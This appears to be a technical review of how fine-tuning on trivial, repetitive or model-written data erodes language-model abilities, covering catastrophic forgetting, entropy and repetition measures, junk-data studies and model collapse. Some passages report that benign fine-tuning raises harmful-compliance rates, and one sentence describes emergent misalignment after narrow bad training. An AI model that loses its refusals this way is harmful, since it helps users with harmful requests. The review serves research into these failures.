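# Capability loss from fine-tuning on trivial, repetitive synthetic data

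## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the terms used here

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to adapt a general model to material such as legal text or to a company's way of answering customers. Most fine-tuning is supervised, meaning the model learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies. According to No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning remains the most widely used technique for training a model after its original training. A model that improves on the new material often gets worse at other things, which can include reasoning and refusing harmful requests. This can happen even when the new material is so simple that there is hardly anything to learn.

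In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher fine-tunes a capable chat model on 9,600 copies of one exercise, the question "What is 17 + 25?" with the answer "42". She tests the model before and after on the same 100 competition mathematics problems and 100 harmful requests. It solves 70 of the problems before fine-tuning and 55 after, and it complies with 5 of the harmful requests before and 20 after. The share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing is its harmful-compliance rate, which here rises from 5% to 20%. Papers often call this the attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking the model.

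Fifteen fewer solved problems could mean that the model has lost some mathematics, or only that it now gives a number straight away without writing out its working. Whether the content of the data caused the change is a separate question. The content of this file is correct, so the cause must be something else, perhaps the repetition, the very short answers or the training settings. If every "42" were changed to "43", the data would be corrupt, which means that its content is wrong or harmful and not merely trivial. The corruption is deliberate if someone planted the errors on purpose. Finding out whether the wrong sum caused a loss in the "43" run requires a comparison with the "42" run. The "42" run serves as a control run, which is a fine-tuning run that matches another in everything except the property under test. If the model solves fifteen fewer problems after either run, there is no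 reason to blame the wrong sum.

### What happens during training

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", it might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on instructions with suitable responses, and on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The model's refusals come largely from these later stages.

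Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the target token. If the next word in the training text is "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss is 6.91 for a target with a probability of 0.001 and 0 for a target with a probability of 1.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, summed over the tokens of the supplied answer. With x for the question and y₁, y₂, … for the answer's tokens:

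L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, never from its own predictions. The question supplies context but no targets. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that anyone measuring how repetitive a dataset is should examine the answers separately. Ten thousand different questions with the same answer still train the model towards a single target.

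The learning rate sets how far each weight moves in one update. In the simplest version of the method, the program calculates how steeply the loss rises with a weight (the gradient), multiplies that by the learning rate, and moves the weight by the result in the opposite direction. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.00005, the weight falls by 0.0001. A batch is the group of examples whose average loss the program uses for one update, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The 9,600 exercises in batches of 32 give 300 updates per epoch, or 600 in two epochs. Batches of 16 give 1,200 in two epochs. Two experimenters can therefore both report two epochs on the same data when one made twice as many updates as the other.

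LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries; a LoRA of rank 8 adds two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. A course lecture, *Finetuning and Adaptation* (2026), distinguishes LoRA, which controls which weights can change, from the learning rate, which controls how much they change at each step. The lecture also lists replay, which means mixing old text into the fine-tuning data so that the model keeps its earlier behaviour. Replay text can also be synthetic; in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) have the model generate it before the new training starts.

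### Measuring how far a model has moved

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability the model assigns to the whole text, with the n-th root taken to correct for a length of n tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Perplexity is also the exponential of the average loss, so the two rise and fall together. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexity across models that split text into tokens differently. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning is normally safe, since fine-tuning seldom changes the tokenizer.

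The KL divergence compares two models with each other. Write π for the original model's probabilities and θ for the fine-tuned model's. At a single position in a text,

D(π ‖ θ) = Σᵥ π(v) · log [π(v) / θ(v)]

where v runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the original model gave "yes" and "no" 0.5 each and the fine-tuned one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With the two models swapped it is about 0.37, so a reported value means little unless the direction comes with it. It also means little without the text on which the experimenter measured it. Movement on "What is 17 + 25?" is what the training was for. Movement on an unrelated essay question is the side effect.

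Researchers measure forgetting in two ways, which can disagree. Marek and colleagues treat it as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which KL divergence measures directly. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) subtract the original model's average accuracy on a suite of earlier abilities from the fine-tuned model's. Their suite has nine categories, including mathematics, general knowledge, coding and the refusal of harmful prompts. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the divergence rises, but the correct answer is still the most likely one, so the accuracy score may not change. Accuracy is more useful for an experiment on lost capability, so forgetting here means a drop, after fine-tuning, in an ability that the training did not target. This definition does not specify whether the model has lost the ability or only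 stopped using it.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data is on-policy when the model being trained produced it, and off-policy when it came from another source, such as a person, a stronger model or a script. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a reward signal scores them, is the standard on-policy method. Joshi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which on-policy data comes from the current state of the model and so changes as training goes on. Under that definition, a fixed set of answers that the model generated before training is on-policy only at the first update.

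The source of an answer does not determine its probability under the model. The "42" file is off-policy because a script wrote it, but the model would have produced the same number. Many chat models would put that number in a sentence, so for them the bare "42" is correct but unusual in form.

### The two meanings of "low entropy"

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is calculated as H = −Σ p · log p, and is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Papers on fine-tuning apply it to two objects and often call both "entropy".

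Answer entropy is the entropy of the answers in a dataset. It is zero for both the "42" file and the "43" file, since each has only one answer. A file with two equally frequent answers has 1 bit, and one with a thousand has just under 10. Liu and colleagues use a closely related measure, the entropy of the individual tokens across all the answers in a dataset. They report 9.18 for answers that refuse unsafe requests, which tend to reuse a few stock phrases, and 12.05 for general instruction data. The lower figure needs some care because their text gives roughly that value as the average of three safety datasets, while their table gives it for only one of them, with 10.05 and 11.11 for the others. Token entropy can also be above zero when every answer is the same. A dataset that repeats one sentence of ten different one-token words has an answer entropy of zero and a token entropy of 3.3 bits.

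*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines predictive entropy at each position as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. In the four-word example above, it is 1.75 bits. It would be 0.24 bits if the model gave "all" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three words 0.01.

Answer entropy and predictive entropy can differ widely. A file of a thousand different sums, all correct, has high answer entropy, but a model that can add will have a predictive entropy near zero on every one of them. Neither quantity distinguishes the "42" file from the "43" file, because each file has a single answer and before training the model puts nearly all its probability on "42" in both cases. The files differ in the probability of the target, which is close to 1 in the "42" file and might be 0.001 in the "43" file, giving losses of near zero and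 almost 7 respectively. Diao and colleagues use the term "confident conflict" for cases where predictive entropy and the probability of the target are both low. The claim that low-entropy data harms a model is therefore ambiguous. It could refer to monotonous answers or to tokens on which the model's prediction was already firm, and an experiment that varies one of these need not vary the other.

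### Where the evidence comes from

The oldest evidence comes from research on continual learning, which aims to train a network on a changing stream of data without overwriting what it learned before. Researchers in the 1980s expected some overwriting but thought it might be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple addition. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it got all of them right, then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth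 round it was 0% (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). Roger Ratcliff published similar findings in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because people forget far less in comparable circumstances. The cause is not a lack of capacity, since the same network can learn both tasks if the examples alternate. French reports the explanation that a network stores everything it has learned in one set of shared weights. Large language models do this too, but the percentages come from a tiny network with no pretraining and shouldn't be expected to carry over.

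*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) notes that researchers commonly use "model collapse" for a degradation in some aspect of a model's output after training on model-written data. More strictly, the term means the loss of variety and accuracy when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. Model collapse is relevant to trivial synthetic data because models write much of the synthetic data. It applies less directly to the addition file, because a script wrote that file and a single fine-tuning run doesn't involve successive generations of models.

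The remaining evidence is about refusals. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content and is not intended to weaken the model's safeguards, but it can still weaken them. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, regard this as a critical failure mode because ordinary users fine-tune models routinely and most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that their model has become less safe. They also see a problem in how safety is measured, and examine how much a safety score shifts when an experimenter changes a seemingly trivial detail of the procedure. In research on emergent misalignment, models are fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow subject and then behave badly across a broad range of subjects. The "42" file is benign. The "43" file is harder to classify because its answers are wrong but do little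 harm.

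## What makes training data trivial, and what such data does to reasoning

The "42" file is trivial in several ways. It contains 9,600 copies of one question and its answer, the sum is easy, and the model could already do it. An experimenter can change each of these features independently, but most published experiments have changed only one or two. A useful description of a dataset therefore includes at least five things: answer entropy, number of repetitions, variety of prompts, difficulty, and how probable the answers are under the model before training.

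### Describing a dataset

When k answers are equally frequent, answer entropy is log₂ k bits. A constant answer has 0 bits, a balanced yes/no answer has 1, and a uniformly random whole number from 100 to 999 has log₂ 900, or about 9.8. A file of such random numbers is trivial because there is nothing to work out, but its answer entropy is high. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999 with an entropy of at most 9.97 bits, so answer entropy alone barely separates them from random three-digit numbers.

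These datasets differ in how much uncertainty about the answer remains after reading the question. A competition problem determines its answer. The request "Give a three-digit number" leaves 900 possible answers, or 9.8 bits of uncertainty, so if every prompt in the file is this request, no model can bring its average loss below ln 900, or 6.8 nats. On the "42" file, the loss can fall to almost zero, after which there is little left to learn. On the random-number file, each batch keeps pushing the weights towards the numbers it happens to contain.

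*TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the result of a fine-tuning run in advance, measures repetition within a file by its n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens:

Repₙ = Σ max(c(g) − 1, 0) / Σ c(g)

Here c(g) is the number of times the n-gram g occurs. A ten-token sentence contains seven 4-grams, so 9,600 copies of it have a ratio of (9,599 × 7) / (9,600 × 7), or 0.9999. With n = 1, the ratio is one minus the type-token ratio, a more common measure that divides the number of distinct tokens by the total. Long texts reuse more words than short ones, so both measures are comparable only between samples of the same length. Neither measure depends on the number of epochs. A file of 400 different examples has the same ratio whether the model trains on it once or 128 times, so the experimenter should also report exposures, the number of copies multiplied by the number of epochs.

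*TuneAhead* measures difficulty by the depth of the instruction's grammatical parse tree. This is a weak measure, because "What is 17 + 25?" and "What is the 9,600th prime?" have nearly the same grammar. The model's success rate before fine-tuning is more informative. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) uses this to sort training questions into five levels by how well the model already knows the answers. Surprise is the model's average loss on the supplied answers before training.

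The table describes four files of 9,600 examples, each used for two epochs. All four tasks are very easy.

| File | Answer entropy | Distinct prompts | Exposures per distinct example | Loss before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 17 + 25?", answer "42" | 0 bits | 1 | 19,200 | near 0 |
| The same question, answer "43" | 0 bits | 1 | 19,200 | about 7 |
| "Is this number even?" for 9,600 numbers, half of them even | 1 bit | 9,600 | 2 | near 0 |
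| "Give a three-digit number", random answer | 9.8 bits | 1 | about 21 | 6.8 or more |

If the "43" run did more damage than the "42" run, the cause could be surprise rather than falsehood. The random-number file would help test this, because it is about as surprising as the "43" file but contains nothing false. The test is only partial because the "43" file contradicts a firm prediction the model already had, and the model has no such prediction for a random number.

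### Trivial content: junk social-media text

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four chat models on Twitter/X posts. Their main definition of junk is a short, popular post, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts have more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The junk and control sets each contained 1.22 million tokens. After three epochs, the researchers briefly instruction-tuned every model so that it would answer questions properly again.

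The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct appear below. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the model was prompted to reason through step by step. RULER tests retrieval from long texts, and in its variable-tracking task the model must find every variable with a given value.

| Share of junk in the posts | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER overall | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
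| No posts, instruction tuning only | 77.2 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 86.3 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 59.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 60.7 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 22.4 |

More junk did more damage, but not in proportion. The first 20% did almost no harm, and most of the fall in reasoning came after junk passed half of the training data. Llama was the most sensitive of the four models. Between all-control and all-junk training, the reasoning score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 88.0 to 83.5 and that of Qwen3 4B from 90.3 to 86.4, while Qwen3 4B's RULER score hardly changed. A second definition of junk, in which GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as superficial or sensational, gave a weaker result on Llama. Reasoning fell from 76.6 to 67.7 with pure junk, but a mixture of 80% junk and 20% better posts scored 77.6.

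Much of the damage in the table seems to occur because the junk-trained model more often answers without reasoning. Llama trained on junk scored 4.6 points lower on ARC-Challenge than the control when it wasn't prompted to reason, and 14.9 points lower when it was. Xing and colleagues sorted the junk-trained model's 501 wrong answers and found that about three quarters contained no reasoning.

Two further control runs, with the same number of tokens and the same training recipe, help show how much of this is due to junk. One used C4, a standard collection of cleaned web text, and the other used randomly chosen posts. The reasoning score was 66.6 after C4 and 66.8 after random posts, while the RULER scores were 90.3 and 76.4. Ordinary web text therefore produced 10.6 of the 20 points of lost reasoning. Xing and colleagues describe the damage from C4 as substantially smaller than the damage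 from junk, which is accurate for long-context retrieval but somewhat overstates the difference for reasoning. Harmful compliance followed a similar pattern, scoring 61.4 without posts, 75.2 after C4 and 88.8 after junk on a risk scale that runs to 100.

The junk posts differed from the controls in more than triviality. Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered reasoning scores by 16.6 points relative to its control, compared with 10.0 for selecting by shortness alone. The junk posts were also more negative, averaging 0.175 on a sentiment classifier's negativity score, compared with 0.058 for the controls. Repetition does not explain the drop in reasoning, since the type-token ratio was about the same in both sets and exact duplicates made up only 5.1% of the junk posts, compared with 14.1% of the controls.

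Later clean training repaired only part of the loss. Xing and colleagues tried instruction tuning on up to 50,000 examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 followed by instruction tuning. Instruction tuning alone worked better, but the best results were still 17.3 points below the baseline on reasoning and 9 points below on RULER. By subtraction, reasoning rose only to about 60, from 57.2 before the repair, while RULER rose to about 85, more than half of the way back. They conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. The C4 result is poor evidence for that, because C4 lowered an undamaged model's reasoning by ten points and so was unlikely to restore a damaged model's.

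Data with good content can also teach a model to skip its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on chemistry answers whose reasoning section was empty or missing. The model quickly stopped producing valid reasoning, even as its first answers in chemistry became more accurate. The "42" file also gives an answer without working, and would probably have the same effect if the sum were hard.

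### Repetition in pretraining

The standard warning about repeated data comes from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were copies of a small subset. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform like one half its size. The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repetitions, while a few repetitions or a very large number did little harm. The peak coincided with training loss on the repeated text approaching zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that at this point the subset is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses much of the model's capacity.

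Repeated data harmed copying the most. The test was to predict the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* written out eleven times in a row. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful repetition count, the model did only as well on this test as one with a third of its parameters, while its effective size on ordinary test text fell by at most 15%. Induction heads, the attention components that continue a pattern by finding its earlier occurrence, also deteriorated.

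If the capacity explanation is right, the "42" file should be on the harmless side of the peak, because one number takes almost no capacity to store. This prediction extrapolates from pretraining to fine-tuning, and from long documents to a single token.

Later work on pretraining treats repetition as a cost to budget for. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) summarises the usual rule that returns diminish after about four passes over the data, and notes that the developers of Phi-4 reported gains for up to 12 passes over synthetic data. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the penalty grows faster than the number of repetitions and is steeper for larger models and smaller sets of unique text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) expresses the value of repetition as

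η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D the total number trained on, and U_eq the amount of fresh text that would give the same held-out loss in a single pass. Suppose that four passes over 10 billion tokens work as well as one pass over 30 billion. Then η is (30 − 10) / (40 − 10), so a repeated token is worth two thirds of a fresh one. A value of 1 would mean that repeats were as good as new text.

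### Repetition in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning on long worked solutions, repeating examples can work better than using new ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three base models without instruction tuning on reasoning traces written by other models. They fixed training at 51,200 updates of one example each and varied the number of distinct examples. They tested the models on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

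Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 38.4% after 128 epochs on 400 examples. The advantage on individual tests ranged from 12 to 26 percentage points. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate to suit the single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition. Most of the gain came within the first 16 epochs, by which point the model could predict 98% of the tokens in its training examples. Smaller or different models eventually got worse with more repetition. Qwen3-8B peaked at 37.6% after 16 epochs and fell to 30.4% at 128. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4%, still above its 8.4% for a single pass.

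Much of the advantage of repetition came from the model finishing its answers more often. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B finished its answer in 31% of attempts after a single pass and in 99% after 16 epochs. Among finished attempts, 43% were correct after the single pass and 41% after 16 epochs. Repetition may still have improved the reasoning, since the single-pass model may have finished mainly on easier questions. But a chat model that already finishes its answers has much less to gain from repetition.

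The finding that repetition caused no extra forgetting is based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Kopiczko and colleagues compared training for many epochs on 200 examples with training for one epoch on larger sets, using the same number of updates. Both lowered the MMLU score, but repetition lowered it less. The researchers did not test refusals, which the base models had never been trained to give.

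*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) supports the main result on a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. With 640 updates and a batch size of 32 in both runs, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, with batches eight times as large, did better still, so variety still helps somewhat when the number of passes is the same.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) took repetition further, using ordinary prose. They trained language models for 20 epochs on 2,000 fiction passages of 256 tokens each, until the training loss was near zero. They then had each model continue a text by always picking the most probable token, which normally makes the output loop. Human judges compared the continuations with the original human text. The share they rated at least as good rose from 25.6% to 42.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and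 from 4.9% to about 34% for the much smaller TinyLlama. The models rarely reproduced their training passages.

The same training made the models far more certain. Llama's average predictive entropy on human text fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and its perplexity on the opening passages rose from 36 to 389. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.6 to 60.2, and DeepSeek 7B's fell from 49.4 to 48.4. Carlsson and colleagues consider the models' abilities mostly intact, but Llama's six-point drop is noticeable given a learning rate of only 0.000001. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) groups hyperfitting with benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training data exactly and still handles new inputs well.

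Tests at the end of training can also miss damage. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, compared a model drilled on the same worked solutions with one trained on its solutions once. Later ordinary instruction tuning left the once-trained model's performance unchanged but lowered the drilled model's to 86.0%, and harsher later training lowered it to 59.3% or less. A third model, which saw the drilled problems equally often but with a new solution each time, showed no such damage. The damage therefore came from repeating the texts, not from having few problems. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost performance. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes other harms that can occur while accuracy stays stable, including worse calibration, less varied output and weaker results on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

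### Difficulty and surprise

Fewer experiments have tested these two properties, and those experiments are less like the "42" file. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, all five models answered factual questions best after fine-tuning on 240 examples, however well they already knew the answers in those examples. Their performance was close to its lowest after fine-tuning on the full datasets. How well the model already knew the answers began to make a large difference at about 1,920 examples, so an experiment with a few hundred might miss the effect of difficulty.

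*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters could learn more from machine-written solutions with wrong final answers than from correct solutions written by people. It suggests that machine-written text is less surprising because it is closer to what the model would have produced, and that a wrong solution still contains many valid steps. The first explanation is supported by the finding that human solutions became more useful after a language model paraphrased them. Kopiczko and colleagues also found little harm in wrong answers. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when every training trace ended in a wrong answer and 37.3% when every trace ended in a correct one. The "43" file has neither advantage, since the model would almost never have written its answer and the whole answer is the error.

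### How the findings fit together

Hernandez and colleagues got their worst results when training loss was near zero, while Kopiczko and colleagues got close to their best. The conflict mostly disappears when the results are compared on the same measure. Hernandez and colleagues judged their models mainly by loss on unseen text, and the repeated fine-tuning runs also got worse by that standard. Validation loss rose for Kopiczko and colleagues, and perplexity rose more than tenfold for Carlsson and colleagues, but the text the models generated improved. Loss penalises a model for being sure of one good wording when the test text uses another, but this doesn't lower the model's score when a reader judges its output or when its answers are checked against a key.

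The stage of training matters too. During pretraining, a model has to learn its general abilities from the data that repetition displaces. By fine-tuning, it already has those abilities, and a few hundred examples may only change which ones it uses. Kopiczko and colleagues offer this as one interpretation of their results, though they consider the cause an open problem.

The content of the examples accounts for most of the remaining difference. Long worked solutions train a model to reason at length and then stop, while short posts train it to be brief. The junk-trained Llama answered without reasoning. If repetition mainly strengthens the form of the examples, repeated training on answers alone should make a model worse at problems that need step-by-step reasoning, even though repeated training on worked solutions made it better. None of these experiments tested that prediction directly.

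### The combination with little direct evidence

There is little direct evidence on data that is trivial, repetitive and synthetic at once. The junk posts were trivial, but people wrote them and few were duplicates. The reasoning traces were synthetic and heavily repeated, but they were long solutions to hard problems. The hyperfitting passages were repeated human fiction. None of these datasets had a constant or nearly constant answer.

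The closest case is a side experiment by Carlsson and colleagues, who kept the number of updates at 5,000 and reduced the number of passages. TinyLlama's output stayed varied with as few as 16 passages but became far more repetitive with eight. Eight was also the batch size, so every update used the same examples, as it would with the "42" file. But the experiment measured only the variety of the model's prose, and the passages were still 256 tokens long.

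Existing results give reasons both to expect and to doubt that the "42" file would harm reasoning. Its loss starts near zero, apart from any loss due to the bare form of the answer, so training has little to change. In one comparison, lists of numbers did less harm than ordinary chat data. However, common optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients, so the weights can keep moving after the loss has almost vanished. Seeing an answer without working 19,200 times may also be enough to teach a model to answer everything without working.

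## When the training data was written by a model

Experimenters who want thousands of easy exercises with some variety usually have a language model write them. The best-known concern about such data is model collapse. The evidence for it comes mostly from long chains of training runs, so its relevance to a single run depends on which kinds of damage appear after the first run and which appear only after many.

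### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (tiny even by 2024 standards), on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it every 64-token block of those articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote its own, and so on up to generation nine.

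When the researchers kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the originals in every generation, performance fell only slightly. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the later models predicted Wikipedia text far better than the original model did. The paper also reports a perplexity of 34 for the model fine-tuned on real articles, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values.

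The decline is easier to see in the samples than in the average. Given a passage about church towers, the generation 0 model continued with revival architecture, and the generation 9 model with a list of jackrabbits in different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with a few passages that it would almost never have produced.

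The method of generation may have contributed to this. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so each dataset was probably less varied than random samples from the same model would have been. They penalised repetition to test whether repeated phrases were the cause, but this made the results worse, and perplexity doubled.

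### Why variety disappears

The main cause in their account is sampling error: a finite dataset never represents its source perfectly, and the next model learns from the dataset. A normal distribution shows the effect. Draw n samples, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define the distribution for the next generation. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by n. It comes out slightly too low on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one:

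E[σ²ₖ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²ₖ

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37% of it remains.

Dividing by n − 1 instead removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) explain in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in any one chain still goes to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because growth in a few chains offsets shrinkage in most of them. With n = 100, the median chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations with the unbiased estimate, and about 13% with the biased one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging collapse by what happens in a single chain, since developers of language models train only one.

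Rare patterns can disappear much sooner. A pattern with a probability of 0.1% has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from 1,000 independent samples. If it is absent, a model that learns only from those samples cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the distribution hardly resembles the original and often has far less variance.

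A larger dataset delays both the loss of variance and the loss of rare patterns. With 9,600 samples, the expected variance falls by only about 0.01% in one generation, and the chance of missing the 0.1% pattern is about 1 in 15,000. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word occurring λ times in the original data has at least a 1 − exp(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. Over ten generations, a word that occurred 10 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving, and a word that occurred 100 times has a more than 99.99% chance.

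These calculations describe models fitted from scratch to their latest dataset. A fine-tuned language model starts from pretrained weights, so a pattern missing from the fine-tuning file may become less likely in its output without disappearing. In a single round with thousands of examples, sampling error alone should therefore do little damage. A larger risk is that the sampling method excluded much of what the generating model could have written.

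### Replacing real data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that collapse depends on discarding the original data. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In one version, the stories generated by each generation of models replaced the previous dataset. In the other, the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals. The table gives the loss on held-out stories. Temperature is a sampling setting, and lower values favour probable tokens more strongly.

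| Model | Temperature | First model | Fourth, data added | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Adding generated stories to the old ones prevented the rise in loss at both temperatures. This also gave later models more data to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which generated stories replaced the old ones but the dataset grew at the same rate. The fourth GPT-2 model in the control had a loss of 2.18, lower than the 2.39 from replacing stories without growing the dataset but well above the 1.74 from keeping the old stories.

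When data was replaced, temperature mattered more than the number of generations. Four generations at a temperature of 0.3 did more damage than ten at 1.0. Generating a file at low temperature to avoid mistakes may therefore remove a lot of variety in one step.

The same paper contains a proof for linear regression. If new data replaces old, the squared error after k generations is k times the first model's. If data accumulates, the multiple is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Generation i supplies 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the multiple. After ten generations, the multiple is 10 with replacement and about 1.55 with accumulation.

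Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, starting from about 12,500 examples in HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset. The models collapsed when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the earlier data. When each round instead used a fixed number of examples drawn from the growing pool, which keeps training compute constant, the loss rose more than when training on the whole pool but usually levelled off.

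GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the dataset does not fit the usual contrast between real and synthetic data. A fixed starting dataset protected the later models, regardless of who wrote it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if the data comes from stable sources. A fixed teacher model that writes a file once is a more stable source than a model that keeps retraining on its own output.

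Part of the argument for accumulation is that it is realistic, since earlier data remains available after a model is trained. That reasoning does not apply to fine-tuning, where experimenters often use only synthetic data. Such a run resembles the first step of a replacement chain, except that the pretrained weights retain much of what the model learned from earlier data. Replay, even of self-generated text, can help preserve this earlier learning.

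### Several claims under one name

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Three concern error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four concern the model's output: variety shrinks towards zero, distinct groups merge or vanish, rare cases disappear, or the model begins to produce material unlike anything in the real data. The eighth is that additional training data improves the model less than the usual scaling laws predict.

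The OPT-125m experiment counts as collapse under only some of these definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the paper, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. The error did not grow without limit, but the later models produced strange new text.

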